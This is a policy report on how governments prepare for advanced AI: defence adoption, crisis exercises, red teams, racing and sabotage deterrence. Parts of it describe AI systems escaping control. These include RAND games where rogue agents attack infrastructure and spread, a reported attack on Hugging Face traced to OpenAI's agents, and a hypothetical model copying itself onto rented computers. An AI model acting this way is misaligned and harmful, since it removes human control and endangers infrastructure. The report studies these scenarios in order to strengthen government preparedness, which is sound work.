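The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 projects that use AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

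Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The staffing figures are firmer evidence because the auditors counted the posts. They also matter for future AI, since Harrigan would give his initiative to the AI office that oversees the division.

The Pentagon agreed to deal with the staffing and to give the council a charter. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that moved the AI office from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let it work much faster. Some analysts had warned that the move could sideline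 the department's AI work.

Recruitment is harder because the Pentagon still has not fully defined who belongs to its AI workforce. GAO lists its recommendation to set a timetable for doing so as open. Meanwhile, the administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress may not grant it, but the request suggests it is much easier to plan for data centres than for the people who would check the systems running in them.

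### The United Kingdom

British defence plans for AI concentrate on equipment for the next few years. In June 2025 the government accepted all 62 recommendations of its Strategic Defence Review. One was to create a "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. The Ministry of Defence promised it for 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion. The ministry's five ethical principles, published in 2022, and its 2024 directive on dependable AI are for the systems it already uses.

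The ministry looks much further ahead in *Global Strategic Trends*, whose 2024 edition covers the period to 2055. It describes possible futures that planners can use as background, but it doesn't fund any work or set deadlines.

Much of the published British work on more advanced AI, such as AISI's tests and the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, comes from parts of government outside the defence ministry. AISI's partnership with the ministry's science laboratory could give the armed forces early technical warnings, but the ministry would still have to decide which training or equipment to change in response.

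### NATO

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles for responsible use, and revised it in July 2024 to take account of generative AI, which produces text and images. It has also bought existing AI quickly. In March 2025, about six months after NATO stated what it needed, its procurement agency bought a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets.

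NATO owns few forces itself, so it relies on its members and sets targets for them in four-year planning cycles. At the rate AISI reported in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete would double about ten times in one cycle. Members could spend years meeting a target for defence against one AI capability and finish long after attackers had moved on to others. Targets for trained cyber staff, backup communications and manual procedures would stay useful for longer.

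In 2025, NATO's science organisation published a survey of technology trends up to 2045. Like the British study, it can help members choose what to research, but it doesn't commit them to prepare.

### China

Chinese leaders set long-term aims for military AI early. In its 2017 AI plan, the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and called for closer links between civilian and military research. In its 2019 defence white paper, it described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI plays a large part in fighting and command.

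Chinese forces were buying more ordinary technology at the time. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study of 343 AI contracts from 2020, found purchases of autonomous vehicles, software for analysing intelligence, and tools to predict when equipment would break down. It estimated AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. Public contracts leave out secret work, and these predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to Chinese plans for more advanced AI.

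In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment would apply to future AI systems as well as present ones.

American claims about China's progress warrant some caution. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, said that Chinese breakthroughs had erased the American lead. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggested that the United States was still ahead, at least in hacking and among released models. Banks asked the Pentagon for its own estimate of the gap between the two countries and a list of the information it would need to improve that estimate.

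### Does fast adoption make a force ready?

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees a danger of falling behind a rival. KJZZ reports that in a January speech at SpaceX, he complained that the Pentagon worked in staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". After the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink described AI as a race the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, which cites Politico. Generous and colleagues argue for adopting AI agents because a state learns what rivals could do with them by using them itself. Their argument supports Hegseth's view that delay is risky.

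*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues more broadly for starting early, because AI could create problems faster than officials can understand them with present methods, and they will need AI to keep up. They first have to train staff, clear suppliers and organise their data, so they can't wait for a crisis to begin. An agency that puts off this work will adopt AI in a hurry when a crisis comes, with less testing and little power to bargain with the few companies that sell the best models.

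She adds that a fixed delay can do more harm as AI improves. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every six months, and an agency always runs a year behind. When the best model can do four-hour tasks, the agency's can do one-hour tasks. A year later, the best model can do 16-hour tasks and the agency's can do four-hour tasks, so the gap has grown from three hours to 12.

The argument is more pressing for civilian agencies than for the Pentagon. By Vaintrob's figures, the Pentagon accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, while civilian agencies such as CISA would handle much of a domestic AI emergency. She also warns that hasty adoption can introduce unsafe systems, give suppliers too much influence over government and lead other countries to speed up their own programmes.

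Critics think the Pentagon has mistaken buying AI for being ready for it. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops need to understand a system's limits and know when not to leave a decision to it. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued, according to Népszava, that an out-of-control AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's.

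Suppose two military headquarters use AI agents to route fuel and ammunition. One keeps its human planners and has them do the job without the agents one day a month, while the other has moved its planners to different work. If the government ordered the supplier to switch the model off for nineteen days, as happened to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the first headquarters would slow down and the second might stop. Judged by the number of systems in use, both would count as successful adopters, even though only the first was prepared for the shutdown.

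Vaintrob recommends measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical experts and building places where staff can try out AI without touching live systems. In Section 1534, Congress set up a task force to provide similar test environments for beginners and experts. Filling the seven empty posts in the Responsible AI Division would be another such measure, since project teams told the auditors they wanted more access to expertise.

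Other analysts object to planning for AGI at all. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that America's preoccupation with AGI was distracting it from putting existing AI to use. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that declaring that AGI had arrived would give policymakers nothing to act on. If these analysts are right, the vice chiefs' discussions of AGI take time away from work on tools that troops could have next year.

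Beall, by contrast, warned in May 2025 that the country might have only three years, or 1,000 days, before AGI forced it to make irreversible choices. The 1,000 days would end in February 2028, about two months after the futures committee closes. He wants faster adoption of AI and better preparation, including early warning of foreign AGI programmes, classified tests for loss of control and a treaty with China.

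Preparing for more advanced AI has so far been a small distraction for defence ministries. Three or four meetings and a report take little money or staff time, and some of the work, such as finding ways for commanders to override an AI system, is useful with today's models too. Jim Mitre, who helped to set up the Pentagon's AI office, said in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that he did not know how AI would develop over five years, but that the consequences of AGI would be large enough to justify thinking it through now.

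The objection is stronger against a large programme. Harrigan wants the Pentagon to study whether it should build AGI itself, in one highly secure project. Mitre acknowledges that such a project makes sense for a country concerned only with staying ahead, but it might spur China to race. It would also need many of the same chips and engineers as the tools Horowitz and Kahn want in service now.

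## Exercises and red teams that test institutions

Officials have to rehearse for an AI emergency to find out beforehand whether their plans work. Rehearsals test institutions, which could fail even in a country with excellent model tests. When AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, it measured what the model could do. A test of the government would start from that result and check how soon it reached the infrastructure ministry, who there was responsible for it, and whether that person could act.

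At an AI company, "red team" usually means people who try to make a model misbehave, while in government it means a group that plays the opponent of a plan or an organisation.

### How an exercise is built

Designers start with an objective specific enough that the players could clearly fail it, such as "issue a lawful order within 24 hours of the first report" rather than "practise for an AI attack". They then write a scenario and assign roles. Players do the jobs they would do in a real crisis, and a red team may play the enemy. Controllers, often called the white cell, control the game's clock, play anyone who is absent and decide what each move achieves.

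During the exercise, controllers introduce events at planned times, such as a call from a journalist or a test result that contradicts an earlier one. Observers record who decided what and when. Afterwards they write an after-action report, which compares what happened with the exercise's objective and lists what to fix. Someone then has to track the fixes, giving each one an owner, a deadline and a new test.

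The quickest form is the tabletop exercise, which takes only a few hours and can reveal that two ministries both think they are in charge. It can't show whether the duty officer would answer the phone at three in the morning, which has to be tested with an actual call.

### Eligible Receiver 97

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes an exercise held from 9 to 13 June 1997, in which the US military let an NSA red team playing North Korea, Iran and Cuba attack it. The team only simulated its attacks on power and telephone systems in American cities, but it did break into Defense Department computers, using tools anyone could find on the internet. Another part of the exercise, largely unknown to the public until 2018, included a mock hijacking of a ship at sea. The red team's targeting officer said that the defenders were on the run by the third day, and that his side had used only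 about 30 per cent of what it could have.

Briefing slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* list the weaknesses the exercise exposed. Nobody coordinated the defence of the Pentagon's networks, decisions were too slow to keep up with the attacks, and the warning system was inadequate. Defenders had great difficulty identifying their attackers and struggled to distinguish crimes, which were a matter for the police, from attacks that called for a military response.

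The Department of Defense's *ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97-1* slides included a plan to check the solutions in later exercises, but real intruders came first, breaking into military computers across the country in February 1998 through a well-known software flaw. Officials worried that a foreign power was preparing for a conflict in the Gulf. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the intrusions confirmed the findings of the exercise, because the legal questions were still open and there was still no effective warning system.

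The Pentagon filled the gap in command in December 1998, 18 months after the exercise, by setting up a joint task force to defend its networks, a forerunner of today's US Cyber Command. The exercise also led the department to appoint a chief information officer, according to E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*. It is still difficult to find out who is behind an attack, which was the main problem for the players in one of RAND's AI exercises in 2025.

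### Millennium Challenge 2002

In 2002 the US military spent $250 million on an exercise with 13,500 service members to try out new ways of fighting in a war set in 2007. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs it from interviews and the official report. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded a red force that resembled Iraq's or Iran's. He expected the Americans to attack, so he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships in the simulation, including the aircraft carrier.

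The controllers refloated the ships. Real troops were waiting and had to land within a 36-hour window, so General Buck Kernan, who was in charge, felt he had little choice. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that restarting gave the military 13 more days of experiment. That is a fair defence, and the American side did apply the lessons of its defeat and fend off later attacks.

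The controllers' next decisions are harder to defend. They forbade the red force to fire on American transport aircraft and told it to put its air defences in the open, where the other side could easily destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as commander of the red force after six days. The official report acknowledged that the controllers had eventually scripted an American victory.

Van Riper's own memo, the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), shows how smaller restrictions added up:

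- The red force could not start any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because the exercise lacked the staff to run around the clock.
- Controllers refused to let terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, because they could not interrupt the computer that was processing the American deployment.
- American ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.
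- From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, so the Americans no longer faced an enemy who could think for himself.

Some of these restrictions had practical reasons, but all four favoured the American side. Kernan's exercise also had two conflicting aims. It was meant to test whether new ideas worked, but it also had to give thousands of troops their scheduled training whatever the result. He could have held the unrestricted contest first and the training afterwards, and reported on each separately.

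Zenko found that some people learned a good deal from the exercise. General B. B. Bell, who commanded the losing fleet, later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. But senior officers told the press that it had validated all 11 of its major concepts, and Zenko describes no programme to fix the fleet's weakness against massed attacks. The Pentagon released part of Van Riper's memo in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

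### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Two influenza exercises give a cleaner test of whether governments repair what they find, because a pandemic followed soon afterwards.

In October 2016 more than 950 British officials, health workers and emergency planners spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic with no vaccine yet available. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 lessons. Social care was a particular weakness, because hospitals would need to discharge patients into care homes that had no plan for a surge.

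By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed eight of the 22. It had moved some of the staff responsible to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. One of the finished pieces was a pandemic bill that officials had drafted after Cygnus, and they drew on it for the emergency law that Parliament passed in March 2020.

The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and 586,000 Americans died. A draft report from October 2019 described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, too little money, and too little domestic production of masks and other supplies. The United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 three months later, which left little time to build factories.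 Deciding which agency is in charge takes much less time, but the White House moved the leading role from the health department to the emergency agency FEMA in March 2020, during the response.

Officials in both countries had an accurate list of weaknesses but had not fixed a large share of them when the pandemic began. Britain had almost three and a half years to act on Cygnus, and the United States had three months to act on Crimson Contagion. An AI plan whose fixes take years would have the same problem if AI capabilities keep doubling every few months.

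### Games about AI crises

RAND has published the most detail about AI exercises. Its "Day After" games last two hours and need no preparation, so the designers can repeat them with different people. Girven, a team member, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later put the number of runs in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise simulating a loss-of-control crisis. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack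 and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted to mobilise forces near Taiwan if China was responsible, and to work with China at once to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

The players also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure, manual backups, a way to reach the companies that make and run the machines, and shutdown switches built into the hardware. In two of the runs, they worried that such switches could harm security and civil rights if they became common.

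These results are a good guide to what officials would ask for in a crisis, but weaker evidence of what a government should buy, because players can ask for a shutdown switch in every robot without paying for it. Players were also told who the attacker was after a week, whereas OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

In another RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it already has AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, players needed to know whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action.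 RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) suggests better biological surveillance and monitoring of how AI capabilities spread.

Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, puts players in charge of the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Drawing on 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races between players made the imagined world less stable, and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Facilitators help decide the outcome of each move, so these findings may partly reflect what they already believed.

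The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises before it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One player usually acts as the AI systems, which have their own goals. The group reasonably used the games to make its story more plausible, but the fact that players found a story plausible does not show how a government would perform.

#### Government exercises on AI

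Governments have published much less. In 2024, the American agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises with companies on AI security incidents and used them to write a guide to sharing information, published in January 2025. Participants in the Ottawa workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe explored possible futures but did not time a response. Harrigan's AGI exercises for the Pentagon are still a proposal.

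Britain's largest recent exercise, Exercise Pegasus, tested the response to a pandemic. It brought together national, devolved and local government over three main days, and the Cabinet Office describes it as the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Its early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, before the full report due that winter. The government also plans an exercise in 2027 on defending the country at home, involving everyone from local responders to ministers. AI could cause or complicate the crisis in either kind of exercise, but neither would test a plan for a model that escapes its developer.

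### The red team for the British capabilities assessment

In 2026, a red team supported by the Government Office for Science challenged the UK's National Capabilities Assessment in sessions on all 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office says the government is now addressing the "systemic findings", but it has not published them.

Covering all 23 was a good choice, because departments might have left out weak subjects if they had volunteered their own. The word "systemic" also suggests that the team found problems common to several capabilities, which an exercise in a single department could easily miss. But outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were or, a year from now, how many remain. Without revealing the weaknesses to an enemy, the government could publish the number of findings, the department responsible for each and the number it has closed.

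This assessment is hard to apply to an AI crisis because of the gap in responsibility that Mengesha and colleagues found. A red team can show a department that its plan is poor, but if no department has a plan, the team has nobody to report its finding to.

The government is also creating panels of outside experts to examine its plans for the gravest risks, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. *UK Resilience Academy* (Jarvis, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from the responsible minister, presents the panels as a response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Outsiders have less reason than colleagues to soften their criticism of a plan, but they still need access to secret material and the right to say publicly when a department has ignored them.

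### What an exercise can prove

The NSA's hackers showed that the Pentagon's computers were vulnerable by breaking into them. A single failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, provided the exercise itself didn't cause the failure. Van Riper's victory held up when this was checked. Staff discovered that an error in the simulation had prevented American missiles from shooting down any missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any of the hits from those air-launched missiles, he found that the fleet would have lost just one ship fewer.

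Success proves much less. Suppose a ministry tests its plan in ten independent runs and it works every time. If the plan really fails with probability p, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Even if a plan succeeds in all ten runs of an exercise, it might still fail in about one crisis out of four. Bringing that figure down to 5 per cent would take 59 runs without a failure. Few ministries could hold that many, and the runs would not be independent if the same officials played the same scenario and remembered the answers. The figure also applies only to crises like those in the exercise.

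#### Assumptions, authority and pressure

Designers often build into an exercise the assumption that it most needs to test. In a 2001 American exercise, controllers told Van Riper that his opponents had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the opponents had never located them. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would do so. Zenko writes that the command then told Congress that the exercise supported its ideas. Cygnus could not have shown that British plans focused too heavily on influenza, because its designers had also chosen an influenza outbreak. Having a red team from outside the ministry write the scenario would partly address this problem.

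The players may also lack the authority of the people they represent. The 50 players in the four runs of RAND's loss-of-control game were 17 people who had worked in government and 33 analysts. This suited the game's purpose of collecting ideas from many kinds of people. But an analyst playing a cabinet secretary can recommend closing data centres without facing their owners, a court or the voters. Real ministers might act more slowly, or faster because they know whom to call. A government that wants to know how long its decisions take needs to include its ministers in the exercise, or the deputies who would stand in for them in a crisis.

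Pressure to get a good result can spoil even the most realistic exercise. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), the Japanese navy lost several carriers when it rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had made the plan. The navy then lost four carriers in the actual battle.

If a failed exercise damages careers, the next designer will write an easier one. A minister who announces beforehand that an exercise will show the country is ready creates the same pressure. Governments can reduce it by writing down what will count as failure before the exercise starts, letting observers report to someone who isn't responsible for the plan, and judging officials by the problems they fix afterward.

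### A test of one ministry's AI plan

A hypothetical technology ministry has a plan for responding to a model that copies itself onto rented computers. As in the earlier scenario, there are four copies at first, and their number doubles every 12 hours. An outside team writes the events for a test of the plan, and the ministry knows which month the test will happen but not which day.

| Hour | What the controllers inject | What the observers record |
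|---|---|---|
| 0 | A computer-rental firm rings the public switchboard about four suspicious machines | When the call reaches someone who knows the plan |
| 3 | The developer denies that the model is its own | Who checks this, and how |
| 6 | The interior ministry announces that it is in charge | When both ministries name the same lead |
| 10 | A hospital turns out to use the same data centre | Whether the order protects the hospital's service |
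| 15 | The data centre refuses to act without a written order | When the ministry issues one that an independent lawyer accepts |

The observers can also time each later step, which Gruetzemacher lists as detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. A ministry might be quick at one and slow at the next. The time to identify the lead body ends only when every organisation involved names the same one, since otherwise the ministry could look fast by nominating itself. The time to issue an order ends only when a lawful one is issued, because an order that a court would cancel doesn't help.

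Six months later the outside team tests the ministry again with different events. The results might look like this:

| Measure | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the lead body | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Time to a lawful order | 60 hours | 24 hours |
| Copies running by then | 128 | 16 |
| Fixes completed and retested | none yet | 9 of 12 (75 per cent) |

The shorter times are encouraging, but with only two tests, they could be due to luck or an easier second scenario. The team should sometimes use a false alarm, such as a customer's ordinary backup that looks like a model copying itself, and mark the ministry down if it shuts the machines off. Otherwise officials will learn that the right answer is always to order a shutdown.

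The share of completed fixes can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the important ones are done. Cygnus would have scored 36 per cent whichever eight items had been finished. If the ministry's three open fixes include the legal power to stop someone else's computer, a score of 75 per cent would greatly overstate its readiness.

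## How preparations affect rivals

Foreign governments watch exercises too. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The episode illustrates the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step for its own safety, a rival mistakes it for preparation to attack and responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

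Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes it hard to tell them apart, because a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Some preparations still look much more alarming than others, and the table ranks them, by judgement, from least to most threatening.

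| Preparation | What a rival may think | What a government could share |
|---|---|---|
| Patching infrastructure, fitting manual overrides | Little to worry about | Nearly everything except unrepaired flaws |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | The testers may keep the attacks they find | Methods and general results |
| Securing model weights, hardening data centres | This could protect a secret project as well as keep out thieves | Security standards, but not site plans |
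| Giving AI to cyber units and military headquarters | An attack could come faster | Rules on human control |
| A secret national project to build AGI | The other side wants lasting dominance | Its existence and size, perhaps inspections |
| Plans to sabotage a rival's AI project | An attack may be close | The conditions for using them |

Even patching software can worry a rival, since a country with well-protected waterworks risks less by starting a cyberwar. But the rival can respond without threatening anyone, by protecting its own waterworks.

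### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

A month after Sputnik, a committee of experts first led by H. Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on American defences. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch intercontinental missiles that would catch American bombers almost defenceless on their airfields. The committee proposed spending an extra $44 billion or so over five years, roughly half of it on fallout shelters, when the defence budget was about $40 billion a year. Eisenhower turned down most of the spending, but the report soon leaked.

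In 1958 American intelligence analysts thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear by boasting about Soviet missile production. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen.

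John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no gap, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s and had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. Soviet leaders had other reasons for this buildup, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, so it is hard to say how much of it the American deployments provoked.

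Some of the Gaither committee's advice was useful even though its forecast was wrong. Dispersing bombers and keeping some ready to take off made a surprise attack less attractive, however many missiles the Soviet Union had.

People who worry more about underestimating a rival than overestimating one can point to the Soviet bomb of 1949, which came well before American forecasters expected it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives a recent example. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that it had built for considerably less than American frontier models cost. Arnold argues that if Washington missed a larger breakthrough of this kind, China could reach superintelligence first and gain global dominance. On this view, underestimating a rival is worse than wasting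 money by overestimating it, because a country could lose its independence.

This is a good argument for precautions such as patching and dispersal, which do little harm if the rival turns out to be weak, but a poor one for attacking. Arnold also imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistaking this for a sprint to superintelligence and sabotaging it, which could start a war.

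### The argument over racing

On 23 September 2026, as Xi was about to arrive in the United States, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development. He said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" and that the country had to keep its lead, MeriTalk reported. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all backed a slower pace that month. Also on 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place.

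This invented game shows where the two sides differ. Each number is the value of an outcome to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is better when

4p > 3p + (1 − p), so p > 1/2.

Inspections that let each side see the other's restraint might then be enough to prevent a race. But if racing while the rival holds back brings lasting dominance, worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and inspections don't help unless they come with a penalty for cheating.

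Stanley is right that holding back alone is the worst outcome in both versions. But his phrase applies to an American pause that China ignores, not to a joint pause, which Sanders has also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate.

Critics of racing think officials may create a race by believing they are in one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will keep an overwhelming advantage. A government that plans for this worst case speeds up, its rival sees this and does the same, and each then has evidence that it was right. The expectation can also be false, as the Allied belief in a German atomic bomb was.

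Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Xi publicly stresses cooperation. In July 2026 he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China has an interest in this position, because shared open models would weaken the American lead. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

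### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a penalty for racing. They argue that if a rival tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate a great power or escape control, that power would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, each side would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In the second game above, a credible threat of sabotage would reduce the value of racing alone from 5 to less than 4.

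A state might begin sabotaging a rival's AI development by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI on their own as one activity that would clearly justify disruption. It also recommends that governments discuss such limits, accept inspections and avoid protecting data centres in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

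#### Seeing the line and crossing it

States have to notice in time that a rival is near the limit. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts a nuclear attack, which is a clear red line, with automated research, which can grow a little with every model. Chip counts can miss a better algorithm, and Arnold adds that spying for warning looks much like spying to steal the technology. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to threaten.

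Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can deter rivals. No rival has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly what response that would bring. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Their critics think it could take days or weeks. Nobody has observed such a process, so a government can't safely base a plan on either estimate.

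They also argue that sabotage can work even if it can't be traced, since a developer who expects mysterious failures has reason to hold back anyway. This reply is weaker, because they also want early sabotage to warn a developer that it has crossed a line. A developer could mistake an untraced failure for a software fault, or blame the wrong country.

#### How much sabotage must threaten

RAND researchers object that giving up a project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Suppose a finished project is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and sabotage succeeds with probability q. If successful sabotage also does extra damage D, the threat deters only when

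q × D > (1 − q) × 100.

D has to be more than 25 if sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, and more than 233 if it works 30 per cent of the time. A state whose sabotage often fails therefore has to threaten much more than the AI project, which raises the risk of war.

MIRI expects sabotage to be weak. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy, and Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that the threat of sabotage is useful even if a rival keeps going, because protecting a project costs money and reveals the rival's intentions.

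Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, offers rough odds. He puts the chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70 per cent. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed the Americans by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the Americans would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

If each estimate is ten percentage points too high or too low, the answer ranges from 15 to 39 per cent. These are one person's estimates, but they show how many things have to go right.

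#### Exposed or protected data centres

Mazarr would do nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that a first strike would achieve little. He thinks this is closer to what kept the nuclear peace, since each side could retaliate after an attack and neither gained by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller also favour a more resilient AI industry and defences against a rival's new weapons.

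Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many uneven steps. If one side made a sudden leap, the other might break its promise or find that protected data centres had made the leap harder to stop. But his plan does less damage than one based on sabotage if a government misjudges what a rival is doing. Protecting data centres is still useful against thieves and criminals. A government that relies on sabotage has to keep its own data centres vulnerable and could start a war because it misread a shipment of chips.

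### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The channel still seemed unfinished two months later. In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it and expected to compare ways of testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details were still to be settled in the following days, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It is unclear whether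 their meeting counted as the promised exchange. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

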